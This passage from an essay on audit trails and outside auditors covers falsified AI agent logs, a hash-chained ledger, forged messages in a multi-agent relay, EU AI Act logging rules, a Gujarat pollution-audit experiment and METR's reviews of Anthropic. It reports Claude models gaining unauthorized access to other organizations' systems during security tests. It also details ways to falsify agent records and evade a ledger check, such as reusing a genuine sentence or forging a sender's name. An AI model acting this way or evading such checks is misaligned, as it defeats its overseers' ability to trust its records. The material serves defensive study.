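The agents were much worse at judging their own evidence. Dai and colleagues traced each quotation to its author and counted it as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts a test result that the harness recorded. Claude labeled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

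The researchers also copied 115 records and removed, altered or added one message in each copy (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one). They refined their method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The readers then judged each version separately.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Genuine records called altered |
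|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude was best at distinguishing false records from genuine ones, but its answers would be hard to use. If 10 records in 1,000 were false, it would flag about 5 of them, along with about 51 genuine ones. Clumsier alterations would probably be easier to catch, and refining the alterations may have removed the clues that Claude in particular detects.

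Readers had particular trouble detecting omissions. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented sentence about passing tests was easier to detect. Claude caught it in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11, probably because the records showed no output from those tests. The researchers had predicted that Claude would miss it.

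The wording of the question mattered a great deal, though. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in those 14 runs, it quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who uses a model to summarize logs should not expect it to point out, without being asked, that a log looks false.

### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy is to add a second writer at two points the harness can't avoid. A proxy logs everything the harness and the model send each other. Another program logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger that the harness can't alter, and a public service timestamps the chain head.

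Two automatic checks then compare the ledger with the harness's record, one looking for omissions and the other for inventions or alterations. In the aider test, the ledger ended with the model's reply, so the sentence about passing tests had no match in the ledger. The two checks caught all 28 of aider's false records.

A harness also writes some text itself, such as error notices, so the checks need a list of exemptions. Results for four sets of records show that this list greatly affects the number of false alarms.

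| Records | Alterations reported | Genuine records flagged for invented or altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The fall from 37 false alarms to 1 on the DeepSeek runs is weak evidence because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. They therefore fixed every rule before starting the GPT-5.5 runs, so the 64 of 66 and the 0 of 84 are the most convincing figures. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but all 15 were missing tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

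The checks flagged all 199 genuine records when the researchers compared them with the ledger from a different task, so the rules were not simply too loose to flag anything. The last row of the table deserves more caution, since five of the 52 detections count only because the researchers, after seeing the results, corrected how their script read one harness's database.

The test raised no false alarms in 140 records, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 agent runs a day would get about 200 false alarms daily, so it would need to test the exemptions on its own traffic first.

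Automatic comparison seems essential. When Dai and colleagues gave the model readers the ledger along with the record, the readers named the fault about as often as before, or slightly less. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped the readers spot alterations.

The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. As built, it took up 2.78 times as much, because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call to the model, too little for users to notice. Like SAGA's monitor, the ledger also creates a second store of sensitive data that somebody has to protect.

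### What the second writer missed

One of the two misses in the GPT-5.5 test involved the last output of a run. The harness doesn't send that output back to the model, so the proxy never logs it, and the researchers could change FAILED to PASSED without the checks detecting it. The other program can log a process's exit code, the number that indicates success or failure. The exit code would reveal a failed test but not a change to the rest of the text.

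Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but the 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. If an agent truthfully reports at noon that all tests pass and then breaks something at 12:10, a dishonest harness could repeat the noon sentence at the end of the record.

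The researchers then changed the check so that each model message in the ledger could account for only one message in the record. The new version caught every attempt in the second round of 50, including 19 reused sentences. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from the Cline harness, where the original version had flagged none.

The second writer also works only if the harness has no other way to reach a model. In the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed every network route except the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. If a company left another route open, its ledger could show no problems even though the agent did much of its work through that route.

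### When both records contain the same falsehood

Comparing the two records cannot reveal false information that reaches both. To test this, Dai and colleagues modified a harness called mini-SWE-agent to report failed tests as passed to both the model and the record. The model's traffic then agreed with the record, but checking the exit codes revealed the falsehood in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

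In two of the modified runs, the agent left the fault unrepaired. When Claude had only the harness's record, it correctly said so both times. When it also had the ledger, it said both times that the agent had fixed the fault, presumably because the two records seemed to agree. So a second record can make a reader more confident in a false conclusion if both records draw on the same source. Vodafone's billing data had the same potential weakness, because it came from the exchange the intruders controlled.

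The operator of the whole system is harder to guard against. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest, because the owner of its database can remove the rule against deleting entries. The public timestamp, like a witnessed chain head, helps only against later rewriting.

The company that supplies the model may have an independent copy of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. The copies cover only traffic with the model, so comparing them with the ledger would not reveal that an operator had falsified the exit codes.

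The provider is not always disinterested either. OpenAI makes both Codex and the models that Codex commonly uses, so a customer in a dispute with OpenAI would be comparing two records that both come from OpenAI's software and servers. Dai and colleagues did not test collusion between an operator and a provider. If the two agreed on a falsehood, comparing their records could not expose it. Exposing it would take someone with a different interest, such as the refund company's bank.

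These tests check agents' records, but the method should work for administrators' actions too, since SAGA's monitor already matches requests with changes to a policy database.

### The right message under the wrong name

A log can contain every message and still attribute one to the wrong agent. Alzahrani and Alaskar found this problem in Connexin, a system they had built for medical research (*Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, 2026). In such a system, one agent might select a group of patients, another check the dosing rules, and a third review the result. If the result is wrong, the hospital needs to know which agent produced it.

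Connexin runs each agent in a container, an isolated software environment, on its own network. Agents can communicate only through a relay, which checks whether each message is permitted, delivers it to the recipient's mailbox and writes the audit log. After the system had passed all its own tests, Alzahrani and Alaskar assumed that an attacker controlled one agent, the worker, and prepared twelve kinds of attack to run 100 times each.

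The isolation worked. The worker failed in all 500 attempts to connect directly to other components or to send messages that the rules did not allow. But six other attacks succeeded every time, or 600 times out of 600. The worker could:

- send a message in the name of the other agent, the reviewer
- resend an old message as if it were new
- read messages meant for the gateway, the component that deals with outside callers
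- mark the gateway's messages as handled, so that it would never process them
- read the whole audit log
- connect to the internet

The twelfth attack, sending a message without credentials, did not apply because the original relay didn't use any.

The log recorded all 100 forged messages as sent by the reviewer. It listed the hijacked messages as handled normally, without showing who had marked them, and had no entries for the mailbox reads. Investigators would have blamed the reviewer and searched its model and data for a fault that wasn't there. Alzahrani and Alaskar say a trusted but false log is arguably worse than no log, because it leads people to make mistakes confidently.

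The relay had accepted the sender's name written in each message without checking it, much as Janus had accepted an agent's claim to a human approver's role. The worker and the reviewer were on separate networks, so if the relay had recorded the network on which each message arrived, an auditor could have seen that messages attributed to the reviewer came from the worker's network, and corrected the log.

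### Names from credentials

Alzahrani and Alaskar's repaired relay gives each agent its own secret token and rejects a message unless the token belongs to the named sender. To stop an attacker from resending old messages, it refuses any request that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a one-time number. Only a mailbox's owner can read it or mark its messages as handled, and agents can't read the log. Alzahrani and Alaskar also removed the agents' route to the internet. The changes to the relay took about 80 lines of code.

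The repaired system blocked all 1,200 attempts, including the 100 without credentials. When the worker tried to write as the reviewer, the log now recorded the worker's authenticated identity beside the name it claimed, so an investigator would see who made the attempt.

The relay slowed messaging only slightly. For a short message, the original relay added 0.29 milliseconds to a direct connection and the repaired one added 0.53. With 16 programs sending at once, the number of messages per second fell from 706 to 651, or 8%. The paper emphasizes that figure, but the loss was 17% with one sender and 15% with four. All these figures are rough, because unrelated programs were running on the same machine and even the direct connection varied by up to 4%. Agents checked their mailboxes only every half second, so a typical message took 265 milliseconds to arrive anyway.

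The 600 successes essentially amount to six weaknesses, each confirmed 100 times, because a script sent much the same requests to software that responded the same way each time. No language model took part, so the results show what a hijacked agent could do but not how often one would do it. Connexin had only two agents, on one machine, and its designers tested the repair against the attacks they had designed it to stop.

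A token, like a signature, doesn't show that a message is true, because a hijacked worker can still send a false dosing result under its own name.

Alzahrani and Alaskar assumed that the relay and the computer running it were trustworthy, which is the most serious limit for auditing an administrator. The relay knows which token belongs to which agent and also writes the log, so whoever administers it can put any name beside any message. If agents instead signed their messages with keys that the relay never holds, a dishonest administrator could still delete a message from the reviewer but could not convincingly invent one. Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest signed messages as one defense against an attacker who can read the relay's traffic or memory.

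### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article also specifies what the logs must contain, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

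Article 12 does not mention hash chains, outside witnesses or any other protection against alteration. It also doesn't explicitly require entries to be true or complete, or the log to name the right agent. Alzahrani and Alaskar conclude that the law implicitly assumes logs are accurate. A regulator might read the article more strictly, because it requires "a level of traceability" suited to the system's purpose, and a log that names the wrong agent arguably fails to provide that. The wording also supports a looser reading, under which Connexin's designers could have replied that their original relay did log events automatically.

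*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are too incomplete to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody carried out.

Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The provider often has the most to lose from what the logs contain. Six months may also be too short. In Athens, the rogue software was discovered about seven months after it was installed, so a company that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the first entries.

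The logging rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 12 kept its wording but will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

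Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission may limit the logging requirement where another law gives equivalent protection. The refund company's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and can order them to preserve data. But the Act doesn't require the second record that would make a falsehood likely to be discovered, and without it, by Hurwicz's reasoning, the fine is a weak deterrent. An honest company handing over SWE-agent's logs would also need that record, because it would have no other way of knowing which calls were missing.

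## Outside auditors who depend on the audited: Gujarat's factories and METR's review of Anthropic

Someone still has to read a company's logs and test its controls. An outside auditor can do this, but may depend on the company for both business and evidence. The refund company, for example, can collect bids for an audit of its administrators, choose a firm known for finding few problems, and decide the next year whether to hire that firm again. It can also hand over the policy log but withhold the bank statements, so that the auditor has nothing to compare the log with. By Hurwicz's reasoning, the auditor also needs guarding if it earns more by staying quiet about a fraud than by reporting it.

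Economists have measured how much this dependence matters for one kind of audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that the regulator's inspections were failing and required yearly audits of the factories most likely to pollute. Each factory hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and send a report to both the factory and the regulator.

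On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify any auditor who filed an inaccurate report and close any factory that broke the pollution limits.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and auditors and factory owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

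### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
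- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

If an auditor invented the readings at ten factories, and each factory had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck (a return visit), the chance of at least one backcheck would be about 89%.

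The rules reserved the colleges for a more heavily polluting category of factory, so the colleges were not competing for these factories' business and had less reason to be lenient. They were still partly in the audit market, because the heavier polluters hired auditors under the same court scheme.

To set the second-year pay, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged these differences for water and for air, and then took the midpoint:

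D = (D_water + D_air) / 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. One flaw in this formula is that an auditor who reported one water pollutant too low and another too high by the same amount could still score zero, because the errors cancel out. However, few auditors would have had a reason to exaggerate a factory's pollution.

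### What the auditors and factories did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to file such a false reading, a drop of about 80%, to around 6%. Auditors' readings in the ordinary system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges'. Readings in the reformed system were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than in the ordinary system, so the reform closed 50% to 70% of the gap.

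A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the reform had also lowered average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement, so the reform did not work just by bringing in more honest auditors. A firm's reports depended partly on who had hired it. A company that wants a trustworthy auditor therefore can't rely on a firm's good record if the firm earned it under better terms than the company offers.

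Some of the 29% may have been honest readings. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance, so they could run their filters that day, pass, and fail a surprise visit the next week. But the low prices and the cluster of readings just under the limit make it more likely that much of the gap came from made-up readings. The researchers also chose which ordinary factories to re-measure partly to include firms working under both systems, so 29% is not a reliable estimate for all factories in the region.

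### Which part of the reform worked?

This can't be determined from the experiment, because the reformed factories got the changes as a package. Incentive pay started a year after the other changes. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further, but they had not randomized that comparison.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had only received higher pay, they could have kept it and taken bribes too. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors could still have won business by being known as lenient. With random assignment at the old price, an honest auditor could not have afforded to take the measurements. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

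Higher pay alone looks like a weak explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do them, while the reform raised average pay by only about 21,000. The average auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, if nobody checked.

The results come from small and medium-sized factories in one state, and the researchers warn that these findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Money raised for the study paid for the central pool. A permanent version would need a lasting source of money that no single factory could withhold, such as a levy on every factory.

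### METR's review of Anthropic

Companies that build advanced AI also bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the dangers its models might pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long section on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims to support its conclusion that catastrophic harm is unlikely. One is that the models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If a model did have this problem, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

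The section ends with several pages of assessment and limitations, including Claude's review of the argument. That review may have merit, but it comes from the company's own product.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether the risk from misalignment was as low as Anthropic argued. Their best guess was that the risk was that low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well.

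An argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited holds only until the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

Anthropic uses automated systems to review what its models do inside the company, often after the event, and it blocks some actions outright. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

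Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of a monitor's failures could help somebody exploit them. But people who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than people who read everything. An outside reviewer with confidential access can correct that impression without publishing the details, but the public then has to trust the reviewer because it can't examine the examples.

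### What METR could see and publish

Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not use company records to check whether the evidence was complete. An environmental auditor in the same position would read a factory's own pollution figures without visiting the site.

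Earlier reviewers from METR had seen more. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) read an unredacted draft and other internal materials, received written answers and interviewed staff. For its March 2026 review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Access therefore varied from one review to the next, and Anthropic had to agree to the terms.

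Even a company that wants to be open may not know what it has left out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

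METR's request helped here before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to work out which records existed. But an auditor who received only the first 141,000 records could not have known that some were missing. To discover that, an auditor needs a list of tests from another source, such as the bills for the computers that ran them.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes to the wording and methodology after feedback from the company, but changed none of their conclusions.

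This is reassuring about one review, but gives little evidence of how the veto affects reviews in general. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the two harshest. The other eight reviewers can truthfully write that the company removed nothing, and the public never learns about the vetoed reviews. A reviewer may also soften a draft to avoid a veto.

In an earlier case, in May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original review of another Anthropic risk report and an updated one, explained the differences, and advised readers to use the original. The original review described how Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. Publishing both versions is a partial remedy because it lets readers see what changed after the company responded, but it would not help if the company could block both.

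### New terms

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The announcement addresses two of the review's limits. Six METR evaluators would work in Anthropic's offices, and the company could not veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It could still require them to redact certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

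The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR published this substantial disagreement while its reviewers were working in Anthropic's offices. They had seen a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data.

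Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

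Wider access therefore did not give the public more to check. METR saw little in October and published its review without redactions. In November it saw far more, but readers had to take a larger share of the argument on trust. They can at least see from the list of redactions where they are relying on METR's word.

### Is METR independent?

Money is probably not the main difficulty. METR (2026) evaluated another Claude model in September under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary. In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

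SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for other reasons. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to decline the audit.

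Gyges is right that a reviewer whose access Anthropic can withdraw has less power than a bank regulator. The social ties are harder to avoid, because few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models and many of them have worked or studied together. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave only reviewers who could not understand what they were shown. Disclosing the ties is a reasonable minimum, and adding a second reviewer from outside that social circle would be better.

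Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, could choose a reviewer without leaving the decision to management. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Comparing the arrangements

The Gujarat experiment compared factories under two systems, while METR's October review is a single case with no comparison. The table therefore compares how the audits worked and can't show which produced more truthful results.

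| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The factory chose | Random assignment | Anthropic and METR agreed on the review |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed rate, later adjusted for accuracy | METR's September evaluation for Anthropic was unpaid |
| Access | Three visits on dates known in advance | The same | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only |
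| Publication | Report went to the factory and the regulator | The same | Public, but Anthropic held a veto |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor | Colleges re-measured 20% of readings | Readers could compare the review with a redacted report |

Unlike many of Gujarat's auditors, METR published criticism that Anthropic would rather not have received. METR may care more about its reputation among researchers than about any one company's goodwill. But a single review can't show whether METR would have been harsher under different terms. The researchers in Gujarat could answer the equivalent question about auditors there because the same audit firms worked under both sets of terms.

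METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in May, October and November 2026 all criticized some of the company's evidence or judgment, but all accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk may simply have been low each time, though a suspicious reader might be reminded of the Gujarat pollution readings that landed just inside the limit. Those readings became evidence of dishonesty only because the colleges went back and measured the true pollution, and nobody can do the same for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

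Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute. If a second reviewer disagreed with METR about the overall risk, it would be hard to tell which was wrong.

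Many narrower claims do have right answers. An auditor can count the responses to a survey, as METR did in the spring, or check what share of the company's AI agents the monitoring covers. A second reviewer could re-check a random fifth of such claims against the original records and publish how often the first reviewer was wrong. This would expose a reviewer who accepted the company's figures without checking them, though it would not settle the level of risk.

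Random assignment would be harder to copy. The Gujarat researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same job. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in October and was talking to several other organizations, but these organizations may not be able to do one another's work. Anthropic also has to trust each additional reviewer with company secrets.

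A planted fault, like the unauthorized change suggested for testing SAGA's monitor, can also test a human auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, but consider backchecks a good substitute for planted faults because pollution varies on its own. The refund company's board could have an administrator make an unauthorized change to a policy that controls no real money, without telling the auditor or the other administrators. If the auditor's report doesn't mention the change, the board has a reason to look for another auditor, even if it can't tell whether the first one was careless or bought.
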